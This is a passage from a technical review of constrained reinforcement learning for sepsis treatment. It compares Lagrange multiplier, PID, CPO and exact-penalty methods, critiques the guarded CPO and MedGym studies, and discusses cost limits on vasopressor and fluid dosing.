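Developers often keep the policy from the last update. In the example, if training stops at a random point in the cycle, there is a one-in-six chance that this policy doses every patient abruptly.

Jain and colleagues prove that, with their algorithm, the average shortfall in reward and the average constraint violation both shrink as training continues, apart from errors in the estimated values. Quadrupling the number of updates roughly halves the bound on each. But the result applies to the average over all the policies from training, and the last policy may be far from that average. To benefit from the result, a hospital would have to save every policy and draw one at random for each patient.

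The average cost also includes the early updates, when λ was too low. Each update in the example adds 16 times the excess cost to λ, so after T updates the average exceeds the limit by λ/(16T). The average is 0.20 after 6 updates, 0.11 after 60 and 0.101 after 600.

Averaging the multiplier doesn't help, because its mean over the cycle is 11.6, and at that value every patient gets gradual dosing. Averaging the saved networks' parameters isn't reliable either, because the resulting network may not behave like a mixture of the originals. A hospital that won't choose treatment by lottery can test the saved policies on new patients' records and keep the one with the highest reward among those that meet the cost limit.

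### PID control

Training usually changes a neural network a little at a time, so its cost drifts up and down instead of switching between two values. The multiplier then swings because it lags behind the cost. It rises for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit and keeps pushing the cost down after the limit has been met.

Stooke and colleagues recognised this pattern as integral control, in which a controller reacts only to accumulated error. They replaced it with proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard engineering method:

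λ = max(0, K_P · current excess + K_I · accumulated excess + K_D · latest rise in cost)

The K_I term has the same effect as the original rule. The K_P term reacts to the current excess and shrinks as soon as the cost falls. The K_D term raises λ when the cost is rising, even below the limit, and has no effect when the cost is falling.

In Safety Gym, adding the K_P term removed most of the swings in a task with a four-legged robot. The term also reduced total violations during training in all four tasks that Stooke and colleagues studied, except at the highest values of K_I. A high K_I also stopped the swings without the K_P term, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

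PID control makes training steadier but does not guarantee that the final policy meets the limit. In the hospital example, setting K_P and K_I to 16 and K_D to 0 soon produces the same cycle of one abrupt step and five gradual ones. Only that ratio of abrupt to gradual steps brings the average cost to the limit.

Later comparisons are less favourable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, found no significant difference between PID and the plain multiplier, even after considerable tuning. In one task with a simulated car, PID had a lower average cost than the plain multiplier (13.7 against 16.7), but the cost that only 1% of episodes exceeded was higher (83 against 64).

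Spoor and colleagues compared the best fixed weight, the plain update and PID on eight tasks, each at two cost limits, and none of the three was consistently best. For the hopping robot, the plain update did best at a limit of 25. At a limit of 400, PID earned slightly more reward (1,713 against 1,683), but the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. They tested only one PID setting, with K_D at zero, so other settings might have done better.

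Good settings can be hard to find. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), which proposes a different controller, varied K_D in two tasks. When a simulated car had to push an object, raising K_D from 0.001 to 1 cut the average cost from 121 to 35. When the car had to press buttons, a K_D of 1 gave an average cost of 114, the highest of the three values tested, compared with 68 at 0.1. *LOCU* (2026) found that when there were several limits at once, only a narrow range of settings kept the costs steadily near them. A treatment policy with separate limits on abrupt changes, underdosing and fluid overload could have the same problem.

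### Constrained policy optimisation

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an algorithm that aims to stay within the cost limit at every update. CPO first estimates how small changes to the network would affect the reward and the cost. It then looks at policies close to the current one whose predicted cost is within the limit, and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. If no nearby policy qualifies, it has to reduce the cost first.

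If a policy gives abrupt dosing to a random 13.3% of patients, it causes 0.09 abrupt changes per patient. Each additional percentage point adds 0.003, so CPO can raise the share only to 16.7%, where the cost reaches the limit of 0.10. It therefore settles on that share, the best the limit allows, instead of alternating between giving abrupt dosing to all patients and to none.

In theory, every update improves the reward and satisfies the limit. The practical algorithm uses linear predictions of reward and cost, so it satisfies the limit only approximately. Developers no longer choose a step size for the multiplier, but they must decide how far the policy may move in one update. Larger moves speed up training but make the predictions less reliable.

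CPO has not clearly outperformed simpler methods in practice. Stooke and colleagues note that plain multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better in the original Safety Gym comparison. *GUARD* (2023), another robot benchmark, found that multiplier methods were generally the safest. CPO-type methods earned more reward but were less safe, particularly for robots with many joints.

### Exact penalties

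An exact penalty charges only for the part of the cost above the limit:

maximise expected reward − κ · max(0, expected cost − d)

An exact penalty applies only to abrupt changes beyond the limit, whereas an ordinary reward penalty applies to all of them. In the hospital example, giving abrupt dosing to a share q of patients adds 3q points of reward. Once q passes one sixth, each further unit of q also adds 0.30 to the excess cost, which subtracts 0.30κ points. If κ is above 10, this loss outweighs the 3-point gain, so the best share is exactly one sixth. The result is the same for κ = 12 and κ = 100, but with an ordinary penalty weight of 12, the best policy is gradual dosing for everyone.

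Developers therefore only need to choose a κ above the best multiplier, without knowing its exact value. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves this when the reward is concave and the cost is convex, conditions that neural-network policies may not satisfy.

A squared penalty, β · (excess)², does not have this property. With it, the best policy in the example exceeds the limit by 5/β, which is 0.05 for β = 100 and 0.005 for β = 1,000. No finite β brings the excess to zero, because a squared penalty is almost flat just above the limit.

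A very large κ causes problems because developers cannot measure the cost perfectly. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) shows that the worst-case error from its algorithm's approximations grows in proportion to κ. Random measurement error can also penalise a policy that meets the limit. If a policy's true cost is exactly at the limit but the measurement is equally likely to be 0.02 too high or too low, half the measurements trigger a penalty. The average penalty is 0.01κ, which is 0.12 points with κ = 12 and 1 point with κ = 100. A large κ can therefore push the policy's cost well below the limit and lose reward unnecessarily.

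Zhang, Shen and colleagues' algorithm outperformed CPO and a plain multiplier method in their tests, and a single κ worked across tasks once they had put the reward and cost estimates on a common scale. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) points to another source of error in such methods, which generally need separate estimates of the cost and its slope. Combining the two estimates biases the update.

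### When the measured cost is an estimate

All these methods require measuring or estimating a policy's cost. With a simulated robot, developers can run each new policy and count the collisions. Offline training doesn't test the policy on patients, so although a program can check whether a recommended dose would be an abrupt change for a patient in a given state, it has to predict how often patients treated under the policy would reach that state.

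Errors in this prediction directly affect the multiplier, λ. If abrupt dosing causes 0.35 abrupt changes per patient but the records suggest 0.08, the cost appears to be below the limit. λ then stays at zero, and training returns abrupt dosing for everyone as a policy that meets the limit. No data from new patients corrects the mistake. If gradual dosing appears to cause 0.12 changes instead of 0.05, neither policy seems to meet the limit, and λ keeps rising, but training never finds one that does.

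The more policies an algorithm searches, the more likely it is to select one whose cost has been underestimated. Suppose 20 policies each have a true cost of 0.12, and their cost estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. Each policy has a 16% chance of appearing to meet a limit of 0.10, but there is a 97% chance that at least one will. An algorithm that picks the best policy among those that appear to meet the limit therefore has a 97% chance of accepting one that breaks it.

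In the bound that Jain and colleagues derive for the average constraint violation, one part shrinks with more updates, but another stays proportional to the largest error in the estimated action values, however long training lasts. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the second part is more than 100 times that error. The bound describes the worst case for online training, but offline training has even fewer ways to correct the error.

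CPO's small steps also offer less protection offline. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024), which applies CPO to detecting faults in machinery, explains that identifying the feasible policies exactly would require precise off-policy evaluation. CPO avoids this by staying close to a policy whose cost it has just measured. In hospital records, the only policy with a directly measured cost is the doctors', so the protection weakens as the learned policy moves away from their practice.

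Off-policy estimates can be badly wrong. In the steroid study, 38.6% of the MIMIC-IV patients died, so the final reward averages about 0.23 per patient, and the intermediate terms could add at most 0.9. Yet fitted Q evaluation estimated the value of the clinicians' policy at 1.84, which is much too high unless the reward used a different scale from the published formula. A similar error in a cost estimate would make a cost limit meaningless.

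Policies trained on a single model of the average patient can also work less well for individuals. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) trained policies with a Lagrange multiplier in simulators of patients with acute low blood pressure, then tested them on simulated individuals under a fixed treatment schedule. Policies trained on the individual's own model kept mean arterial pressure at 65 mmHg or higher for 78% of the time, compared with 53% for policies trained on a model of the whole population. The test covered only ten patients, and the results varied widely between them.

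Developers can reduce the risk by being cautious when cost estimates are uncertain. The steroid study used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated values of doses that doctors rarely gave. Applied unchanged to costs, the same method would make those doses look safer, so the correction has to raise cost estimates instead.

Developers can also train with a stricter limit than clinicians want. Spoor and colleagues raise this possibility because individual training runs can exceed a limit that the average run meets. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020) tightens its constraints with safety margins called backoffs. With a limit of 0.10 and a margin of error of 0.013, developers would accept only policies with an estimated cost of 0.087 or less. In the hospital example, this reduces the best lottery's reward from 8.5 to 8.37. The margin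 covers random error but not bias from unrecorded reasons for treatment, so a narrow confidence interval does not prove that a policy is safe.

### Who should choose the limit

How much hazard to allow is a judgement about acceptable harm, so the doctors and safety staff who answer for patients' treatment should decide it together with patients or their representatives. Developers should show them the benefits and drawbacks of each limit.

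Spoor and colleagues point out that robotics researchers often set cost limits arbitrarily. They recommend testing algorithms at limits from both the steep and the flat parts of the reward-cost frontier. This makes sense for comparing algorithms, but the steepness shows only how much a stricter limit would reduce reward, not how badly an abrupt dose change would hurt a patient.

Current practice is a reasonable starting point for a limit on abrupt vasopressor changes. In the York study, about 3% of the doctors' patients had a jump from no drug to the top dose level or back, which suggests a limit of roughly 0.03 such jumps per patient if few patients had more than one. Practice is a weaker guide where doctors may often be wrong. Clinicians in the AI Clinician study left very low blood pressure almost untreated more than half the time, and a limit based on that rate would allow the policy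 to repeat the suspected error. Direct evidence of harm, such as how often an abrupt change leads to a disturbed heart rhythm in similarly ill patients, would be a better basis for a limit. For some hazards, such as low blood sugar during insulin treatment, developers can start from published clinical targets.

The people choosing the limit also need to see the frontier in clinical terms. They should set the limit before the developers score the final policy on a separate group of patients, so that nobody can relax it to fit the result. In the hospital example, raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.10 allows five more abrupt changes per hundred patients and, on the York scale, would save one life for every three additional changes. A panel seeing these figures should consider a higher limit, but only after checking whether the estimated survival gain is real.

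## Explicit cost limits in sepsis treatment

A program can detect an abrupt dose change in a policy's recommendation, but it has to predict the dose's effects on the patient. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, trained a sepsis policy under limits on two such effects, low oxygen and low urine output. They also limited how often the policy may reach combinations of patient and dose that are rare in the hospital records.

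### One reward and three costs

Yan and colleagues divided 18,923 MIMIC-III stays into four-hour steps. At each step, the policy chooses a fluid volume and a vasopressor dose from continuous ranges, rather than from the coarse dose levels used in the York study and the AI Clinician. The reward at each step is the reciprocal of the SOFA organ-failure score.

SOFA scores run from 0 to 24, and using the reciprocal of the score as the reward gives most weight to patients who are nearly well. Suppose half the patients score 2 and half score 10, so the average reward is 0.30. Halving the scores of the sicker patients raises the average to 0.35, a gain of 17%. Halving the scores of the healthier patients raises it to 0.55, a gain of 83%. A large increase in this reward can therefore come mostly from patients who were in little danger.

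One physiological cost applies when oxygen saturation falls below 92%, and the other when urine output falls below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per hour. Separate cost limits set how much of each cost the policy may accumulate. For example, if each four-hour step with low oxygen added 1 to the cost, a limit of 2 would allow an average of eight hours of low oxygen per patient. Yan and colleagues give the thresholds but not the cost limits, so readers cannot tell how much low oxygen or low urine output they allowed.

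The third cost, g(s, a), is 1 when the combination of patient state s and treatment a lies outside the region that the records cover, and 0 otherwise. Its expected total also has a limit.

A small limit on the average number of steps spent outside the region keeps most patients inside it throughout. Without discounting, a limit of 0.05 steps per patient means that at most 5% of patients ever leave, because each patient who leaves adds at least one step to the total. With γ = 0.99 and 20 steps, the same limit guarantees only that no more than about 6% leave.

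### Training inside the records

The first of the method's three stages fits a classifier, which Yan and colleagues call the guardian, to decide which combinations count as outside. In their theory, the guardian is the smallest region of a certain mathematical form that contains all but a chosen share of the recorded combinations. In the experiments, they used a simpler version that estimates how densely the records surround each combination and sets a density threshold so that the chosen share falls below it.

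The share of the doctors' steps that count as outside affects how strict the limit is. If it is 1%, the doctors average 0.2 outside steps per patient over 20 steps, and a limit of 0.05 would require the policy to be more conventional than they are. Some patients are also so unusual that every dose counts as outside, so the policy cannot avoid a cost on their first step.

The second stage builds a model of how patients respond to treatment. Given a state and a treatment, the model finds the most similar recorded steps and predicts the response from what happened to those patients afterwards. The third stage uses constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to train the policy on patients simulated by this model, under all three limits.

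The patient model's 13 features do not include blood pressure, a serious omission because low blood pressure is the main reason for giving vasopressors. Yan and colleagues kept only the changing measurements whose correlation with SOFA exceeded 0.2 in either direction. Blood pressure may correlate weakly with SOFA because doctors adjust vasopressors to keep it near a target, so very sick patients can have the same pressure as others. The policy cannot distinguish between two patients who match on all 13 features, even if one has a mean arterial pressure of 45 mmHg and the other 75 mmHg.

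The limit on unfamiliar treatment cannot correct this, since both patients are well represented in the records. It also allows mistakes that doctors make often. For example, it would allow very low blood pressure to go untreated, as clinicians did in more than half of the relevant steps in the AI Clinician study. The physiological limits are meant to catch such harmful habits, but they would catch this one only if low blood pressure led to low oxygen or low urine output in the model.

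### What each limit added

Yan and colleagues compared their full method with versions that lacked one or both kinds of limit. They trained the versions without physiological limits using trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the unconstrained method on which CPO builds. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Policy | Limits on oxygen and urine | Unfamiliar treatment | Estimated mortality | Average change in vasopressor dose |
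|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | No | Allowed | No estimate | 48.1 |
| CPO | Yes | Allowed | No estimate | 50.5 |
| Guarded TRPO | No | Reward penalty | 2.32% | 1.24 |
| Guarded CPO | Yes | Cost limit | 1.38% | 4.34 |
| Doctors | – | – | 6.32% | 4.34 |

Without the guardian, both policies changed the vasopressor dose about 11 times as much per step as the doctors did, and TRPO changed the fluid dose more than 250 times as much. The physiological limits alone did not prevent this. CPO reduced the number of steps with unsafe oxygen or urine output in the simulation, but it used doses that no doctor would give. A likely reason is that the patient model always predicts from the nearest record in the data. If nobody received ten times the usual maximum dose, the model predicts the response to that dose from patients who received the usual maximum.

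The guardian made much more difference than the physiological limits. Guarded CPO reduced steps with low urine output by 19.6% compared with the doctors, but guarded TRPO, which had no limit on urine output, reduced them by 19.0%. Guarded CPO reduced steps with low oxygen by 49.8%. Guarded conservative Q-learning, which also had no physiological limits, achieved the largest reduction in low-oxygen steps, 59.4%, but it increased steps with low urine output.

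These figures compare the policies with doctors, so they do not show whether any policy met its cost limits. The halving of low-oxygen steps is surprising because the policy does not control the ventilator or the oxygen supply. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs and lower oxygen saturation, but some of the reduction in low-oxygen steps may come from confounding, for example if doctors usually gave a certain dose to patients whose breathing was already improving.

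Guarded TRPO and guarded CPO also penalise unfamiliar treatment differently. Guarded TRPO subtracts a large number from the reward whenever the policy leaves the region of familiar treatment, whereas guarded CPO keeps the hazard as a separate cost. The two methods therefore differ in both their physiological limits and the form of the guardian. Testing a version with the guardian as a cost limit but no physiological limits would show which difference produced the lower mortality estimate.

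### Why restricted policies earned more reward

With every training method that Yan and colleagues tested, the guarded version earned more reward than the unguarded one. Within the model used for training, the best restricted policy cannot beat the best unrestricted one, because a restriction removes options. The guarded versions must therefore have earned more either because the evaluation differed from the training model or because training failed to find the best policy.

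Yan and colleagues favour the first explanation. They argue that the guardian keeps the policy where the model's predictions are reliable, so the policy's performance carries over to the evaluation. That would explain the result if the unguarded policies had learned to exploit errors in the training model.

But training may also have failed. Doses far beyond any in the records all have almost the same nearest records, so changing the dose barely changes the predicted reward. Once a policy chooses such doses, training has almost no gradient to move it back. A penalty or limit on unfamiliar treatment would keep the policy in the range where the dose still affects the predicted reward.

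Scoring the policies in the training model would help distinguish between the explanations. If an unguarded policy earned more reward than its guarded version there but less in the evaluation, it probably exploited errors in the model. If it earned less in both, training failed to find a better policy that was available to it. The restriction would not have improved the best achievable treatment in either case.

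Guarded CPO, which adds only the physiological limits to guarded TRPO, had a similar reward and lower physiological costs. The rewards may have been similar because the limits rarely conflict with the reward. Low urine output also worsens the SOFA score, and low oxygen often accompanies a worse score.

### How much the 78% reduction shows

Yan and colleagues report that estimated mortality was 78% lower and reward 51% higher with guarded CPO than with clinicians. Both figures are retrospective estimates from a simulation, and no patient received treatment from the policy. The simulation starts from recorded patients, applies the treatments the policy chooses, and uses similar past patients to predict what happens next. Estimated mortality is the share of simulated patients who die before the simulation ends.

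The simulated stays last 20 steps, a little over three days, so the estimates miss later deaths. More importantly, the patient model used for evaluation works the same way as the one used for training and draws on the complete dataset, including the training records. If the training model makes a harmful dose look beneficial, the evaluation model will probably do the same.

The estimates also improve as the policies depart from the doctors' practice:

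| Policy | Agreement with doctors | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded conservative Q-learning | 91% | 5.53% |
| Guarded variant of conservative Q-learning | 83% | 5.17% |
| Variant of conservative Q-learning | 83% | 4.81% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 79% | 4.86% |
| Guarded TRPO | 57% | 2.32% |
| Guarded CPO | 55% | 1.38% |

The model predicts the greatest benefit where it has the fewest relevant records, although this does not prove that the gains are false. In the table, the guardian raised the mortality estimate for both kinds of conservative Q-learning even though it also raised their reward, which contradicts the claim by Yan and colleagues that it further reduced mortality estimates. A higher 1/SOFA reward therefore does not reliably mean fewer deaths, even in the simulation.

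The method's mathematical guarantees offer little reassurance about these numbers. Yan and colleagues prove that a policy will meet its true limits with high probability if training uses stricter limits, with a margin large enough to cover errors in the patient model. One part of that margin covers everything after step H:

γ^(H+1) · (2 − γ) · c_max / (1 − γ)²

Here c_max is the largest cost of a single step. With γ = 0.99, H = 20 and c_max = 1, this part alone is about 8,200. The total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so no limit could be tightened by that much. Bringing this part below 1 would require the policy to stay within the records for more than 900 steps, or about five months. A theorem for stays that end after 20 steps could omit this term but not the other part of the margin, which depends on estimating a probability density in 28 dimensions (13 features before treatment,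 13 after it and two doses), where even several hundred thousand recorded steps are sparse.

The guarantee for the guardian applies to the mathematical region in the theory, not to the density estimate used in the experiments. The preprint also gives two different error bounds. If the share of records that the guardian may exclude differs by one percentage point from the share assumed in the theory, the theorem implies that 13 records are enough for 95% confidence, while the last inequality in its proof implies about 15,000. The study had enough records for either bound, but the calculation wrongly assumes that consecutive records from the same patient are independent.

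### A vasopressor penalty and a lactate cost in MedGym

In *MedGym*, Wang and colleagues divide the signals differently. Their sepsis version has 770 simulators, each fitted to the record of one patient. The policy controls oxygen supply, vasopressors and fluids for 96 hours. Its reward at each moment is

b = −SOFA(x, u) − λ_v · Vaso(u)

where x is the patient's state, u is the treatment, SOFA is a smoothed version of the score and λ_v is a penalty weight on the vasopressor dose. The constraint cost counts violations:

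c = 1[vasopressor dose ≥ v̄] + 1[lactate ≥ 4] + 1[oxygen saturation ≤ 88%]

Each bracketed condition adds 1 when it is true. Lactate is in millimoles per litre, and v̄ is a fixed dose threshold. The average cost over the 20 treatment decisions in a stay must not exceed 0.1, which allows two violations per stay.

This design penalises vasopressors in three ways. A high dose can exceed the threshold in the cost function, and every dose incurs the λ_v penalty. The dose also raises SOFA, because the score counts vasopressor use as a sign of circulatory failure. Counting it makes sense when SOFA is used to measure how ill a patient is, since patients who need more of the drug are usually sicker. When SOFA is used as a reward, however, the policy can improve the score by withholding the drug from a patient who needs it.

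The state does not include blood pressure, so the reward registers the danger of withholding vasopressors only through their effects on other measurements. Each simulator combines simple equations with a neural network that corrects them. The equation for lactate is

rate of change = k₇ · Vaso + k₈ · (oxygen deficit) − k₉ · (excess lactate) − k₁₀ · Fluid

If the coefficients are positive, vasopressors raise lactate and fluids lower it. In the other equations, vasopressors reduce urine output and have no direct benefit, while fluids improve oxygen and urine output and do no harm. Based on these equations alone, the best treatment would be as much fluid as possible and no vasopressors. The neural network can learn that vasopressors help, but only from one patient's record.

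Higher lactate also worsens almost every part of the reward. In the equations, it lowers oxygen, consciousness and urine output, and raises bilirubin, a sign of liver failure. A limit on lactate therefore pushes the policy in much the same direction as the reward, so the simulator is a poor test of how much survival or recovery a policy must give up to meet a limit. Wang and colleagues describe *MedGym* as a research benchmark, and warn that researchers cannot use past records to confirm how patients would have responded to other treatments.

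### Did the lactate limit hold?

Wang and colleagues used TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier to train policies on three kinds of simulator: one for the individual patient, one for a cluster of similar patients, and one for the whole population. They tested each policy on the individual simulators of 70 patients. Treatment decisions occurred either every 4.8 hours or at times the policy chose.

| Simulator used for training | Timing | Average SOFA | Time with lactate below 4 (standard deviation) |
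|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's own | Fixed | 6.41 | 97.5% (12.7) |
| Patient's own | Chosen | 6.20 | 96.0% (13.8) |
| Cluster | Fixed | 7.23 | 91.5% (23.6) |
| Cluster | Chosen | 7.16 | 88.4% (25.6) |
| Population | Fixed | 7.96 | 89.2% (29.5) |
| Population | Chosen | 7.45 | 89.4% (24.1) |

Under the population policy with fixed timing, lactate was at least 4 about 10.9% of the time. If the same share applied at the evenly spaced decisions, lactate alone would put the average cost at 0.109, above the limit of 0.1 even before counting high vasopressor doses or low oxygen. The policy may have met the limit on the population simulator but exceeded it on individual patients, who respond differently. A hospital would face the same difficulty because it would not have a simulator fitted to a new patient's full record.

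The standard deviation of 29.5 shows that the hazard was unevenly distributed across patients. With an average of 89.2%, the largest possible standard deviation is about 31, which would occur if some patients had high lactate all the time and the others never did, so the actual pattern must have been close to that. About seven or eight of the 70 patients probably accounted for most of the time with high lactate. A limit on the average does not distinguish this from every patient having high lactate for a few hours.

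The published training settings may also have weakened the limit. The multiplier λ changes by 0.05 times the excess cost after each of about 98 batches of simulated treatment. If λ starts at zero and the cost stays 0.1 above the limit, λ reaches only 0.49. Lowering SOFA by one point for 4.8 hours adds 4.8 to the reward if the program counts time in hours. Unless training rescales the reward and cost, avoiding a violation would be worth only about a tenth of that improvement. A larger step size, or a check that λ had stopped rising, would guard against this.

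*MedGym* also includes a guarded version of conservative Q-learning that penalises unfamiliar treatment in the training loss. It adds a term to the loss when the network gives a high value to a state and treatment far from the average record. This rule is cruder than a density estimate. It can penalise standard treatment for the sickest patients, whose measurements are far from average, and it can accept a rare combination near the middle of the data.

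When Wang and colleagues trained on fixed records from the whole population, this method kept lactate below 4 89.6% of the time, compared with 78.8% for ordinary deep Q-learning. The final SOFA scores were 7.06 and 9.34, respectively. These averages cover only ten patients, and the extra term may not account for the difference, because this method also includes the usual caution of conservative Q-learning.

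### Harm between decisions

Counting violations only when the policy makes a decision misses any that begin and end between decisions. In *MedGym*, the reward accumulates over the whole interval between decisions, but the cost depends only on the patient's state at the start of the interval. A patient whose lactate rises above 4 an hour after one decision and falls again before the next incurs no cost.

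The gap becomes larger when the policy chooses its own timing, with intervals from half an hour to 36 hours. Suppose a policy uses half-hour intervals for 17 of its 20 decisions and intervals of 36, 36 and 15.5 hours for the other three. If lactate is high throughout the two longest intervals and low otherwise, the average cost is 2/20 = 0.1, which meets the limit even though the patient has high lactate for 72 of the 96 hours. With decisions every 4.8 hours, two intervals of high lactate would last 9.6 hours.

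Wang and colleagues give both kinds of policy the same number of decisions so that they face the same limit. This equalises the number of violations allowed, but the hours of harm can still differ. In their results, letting the policy choose its timing improved average SOFA for all three training simulators, while the time with safe lactate fell slightly for two and barely changed for the third. The differences are small compared with the variation between patients, so they do not show that the policies exploited this weakness in the limit. Adding up the cost over time, as is already done for the reward, would make the limit account for the duration of harm.

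A companion paper by Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, sets a stricter requirement. The patient's state must remain in a safe region for the entire stay with at least a chosen probability:

P(xₜ is safe at every time t from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − α

A program cannot check every moment in advance, so the method applies a stricter condition at each decision. The patient must be far enough inside the safe region to stay there, with high probability, until the next decision. For example, if lactate must stay below 4 and can rise by at most 0.2 per hour, it has to be below 3.8 when the next decision is one hour away and below 2.0 when it is ten hours away. A patient with a lactate of 3.5 can still receive treatment, but the next decision must come within two and a half hours.

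Because the risk accumulates over decisions, each decision needs a tight limit. With up to 20 decisions, limiting the failure probability to 0.25% at each keeps the overall probability at or below 5%. Limits of this kind protect individual patients better than an average cost limit does, but they can be impossible to satisfy for patients whose lactate is already above 4 when treatment starts. Developers would need a separate rule for these patients, such as a deadline for bringing lactate down.

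Wang and colleagues build the tightened condition from each interval's length and the states recorded at its start and end. These records can miss a temporary peak, such as lactate reaching 5 between measurements of 3.0 and 3.2. The method therefore depends on assumptions about how fast the patient's condition can change, and infrequent laboratory tests provide little evidence for them. Blood pressure is easier to monitor, but it can collapse within minutes, so a safe margin for an interval of several hours might be too large to be useful.

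The companion paper reports that, for several constrained training methods, choosing when to make decisions improved both safety and treatment effectiveness compared with spacing them evenly. In the *MedGym* results, average SOFA also improved, but lactate safety did not improve consistently. This difference may be partly because the *MedGym* policies did not use the tightened condition.

### Filtering recommendations

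Developers can also use a safety filter, or shield, to check each recommendation just before a doctor sees it. Yan and colleagues consider real-time corrections infeasible for medical treatment, so they apply their restrictions during training.

This seems too pessimistic for a system that only advises doctors. The guardian needs only the patient's measurements and the proposed doses, so a program could run it at the bedside and withhold any recommendation that falls outside the records. It could also compare the proposed vasopressor dose with the current one and flag an abrupt change. Neither check requires predicting the patient's response. A filter for low urine output would be harder to build, because it would have to predict the effect of a dose several hours later.

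A filter is useful even when training includes the same restriction, because it applies to every recommendation and not only to the average. However, it can change which states patients reach. If the policy recommends a large dose and the filter substitutes a small one, the patient may reach a state for which the policy has no good treatment, and the policy's estimated survival and costs no longer apply. Developers should therefore include the filter in simulated training and evaluation. When a patient is so unusual that every dose lies outside the records, the safest response is to give no recommendation and tell the doctor why.

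### No limit on dose changes

None of these systems puts a cost limit on changes in the vasopressor dose:

| System | Limits on the patient's state | Restriction on the vasopressor dose | Restriction on dose changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Oxygen saturation, urine output | Only through the limit on unfamiliar treatment | None, but measured afterwards |
| Wang and colleagues, sepsis | Lactate, oxygen saturation | Reward penalty and cost above a threshold | None |
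| Wang and colleagues, acute low blood pressure | High blood pressure, lactate, urine output, blood oxygen | Reward penalty | None |

The companion paper's safety requirement also applies only to the patient's state. Such limits could discourage an abrupt change if it led to a measured violation, but a brief heart-rhythm disturbance would not affect lactate or urine output at the next decision.

Guarded CPO and the doctors both changed the vasopressor dose by an average of 4.34 per step. Guarded CPO could still have made dangerous jumps, because ten changes of 4.34 have the same average as one change of 43.4 and nine steps with no change. The scale is also unclear, since a change of 4.34 in the York study's units would be more than five times the typical dose at the top level. Counting changes above a clinical threshold, as Jia and colleagues did, would be more informative.

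A limit on dose changes would require the state to include the previous dose, which neither sepsis system lists among its features. The version of *MedGym* for acute low blood pressure comes closer, because its state includes an estimate of the vasopressor's current effect, C_e, which follows the dose with a short delay. Developers could set the cost to max(|u − C_e| − k, 0), where u is the new dose and k is the largest difference allowed at zero cost. During a gradual increase, C_e would keep up with the dose and the cost would stay at or near zero, but a sudden jump would make the difference large. This version also includes mean arterial pressure, so developers could remove the cost for patients in sudden shock.

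## Cost functions learned from clinicians' records

Yan and colleagues wrote their cost functions by hand, and a hand-written cost function covers only the hazards its writers thought to include. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) proposes inferring the cost function from hospital records instead, on the assumption that doctors already avoid what is dangerous.

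### Written costs as a comparison

The researchers compared their learned cost with a simple one of their own. The simple cost is 1 for any four-hour step with more than 2,000 mL of fluid or a vasopressor dose above a set level, and 0 for every other step. Giving 2,100 mL therefore incurs the same penalty as giving 3,000 mL, so the cost does not discourage larger excesses once a policy has exceeded the threshold. The threshold is also the same for every patient, regardless of what they can tolerate. Two litres in four hours may be right for someone who has lost a great deal of fluid, while half as much could fill the lungs of a patient with a failing heart. A hinge like the one in the York study would give larger excesses a higher penalty. Fitting the threshold to the patient is harder, because somebody would have to write a rule for every relevant combination of conditions.

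Another cost in the comparison came from OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The researchers trained sepsis policies with each of the three costs and with none. One of their methods was a constrained decision transformer (CDT), a network that treats a patient's stay as a sequence and predicts the next dose, given a target return and a cost limit. The main score, ω, reflects whether patients did better when their doctors' doses were close to the policy's. A policy whose recommended doses were unrelated to survival would score about 50%.

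With CDT, policies trained with either written cost scored lower than the policy trained with no cost. Even a good cost can lower the score, because a constraint removes options and the score, ω, does not count hazards. The ranking also changed with the training method. Under BCQ-Lag, which combines a Lagrange multiplier with a rule that keeps the policy close to recorded doses, the GPT-4 cost scored higher than the learned one. The experiment therefore gives no general reason to prefer learned costs to written ones.

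Written rules can work well when they come from treatment guidelines. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) describes policies trained on MIMIC-III. Each action that broke a rule based on the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's guidelines, such as giving high-dose vasopressors before enough fluid, incurred a cost of 1, and the average cost per step had to stay at or below 0.10. The table shows two versions, one using structured data alone and one using a richer description of the patient.

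| Policy | Cost limit | Estimated value | Guideline violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 0.528 | 7.9% |
| Structured data | No | 0.591 | 18.2% |
| Structured data | Yes | 0.582 | 7.8% |
| Richer description | No | 0.679 | 13.1% |
| Richer description | Yes | 0.662 | 5.3% |

The limit more than halved the violations and reduced the two policies' estimated advantage over clinicians by only 14% and 11%. Both policies ended below the 10% violation limit, where an adjustable multiplier should decrease, so the penalty weight may have been higher than necessary. The violation count uses the same rules as the training, so it misses any hazards those rules omit.

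### From avoided treatment to a cost

In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, developers supply the reward and a set of demonstrations, and the algorithm infers constraints that would explain the demonstrations. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this learning the "do not do that" part of a task. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses an earlier idea that if a demonstrator could have obtained more reward by some route and did not take it, an unseen constraint must have prevented it. It also ranks the possible constraints by assuming that demonstrators choose routes partly at random, with probability proportional to exp(return).

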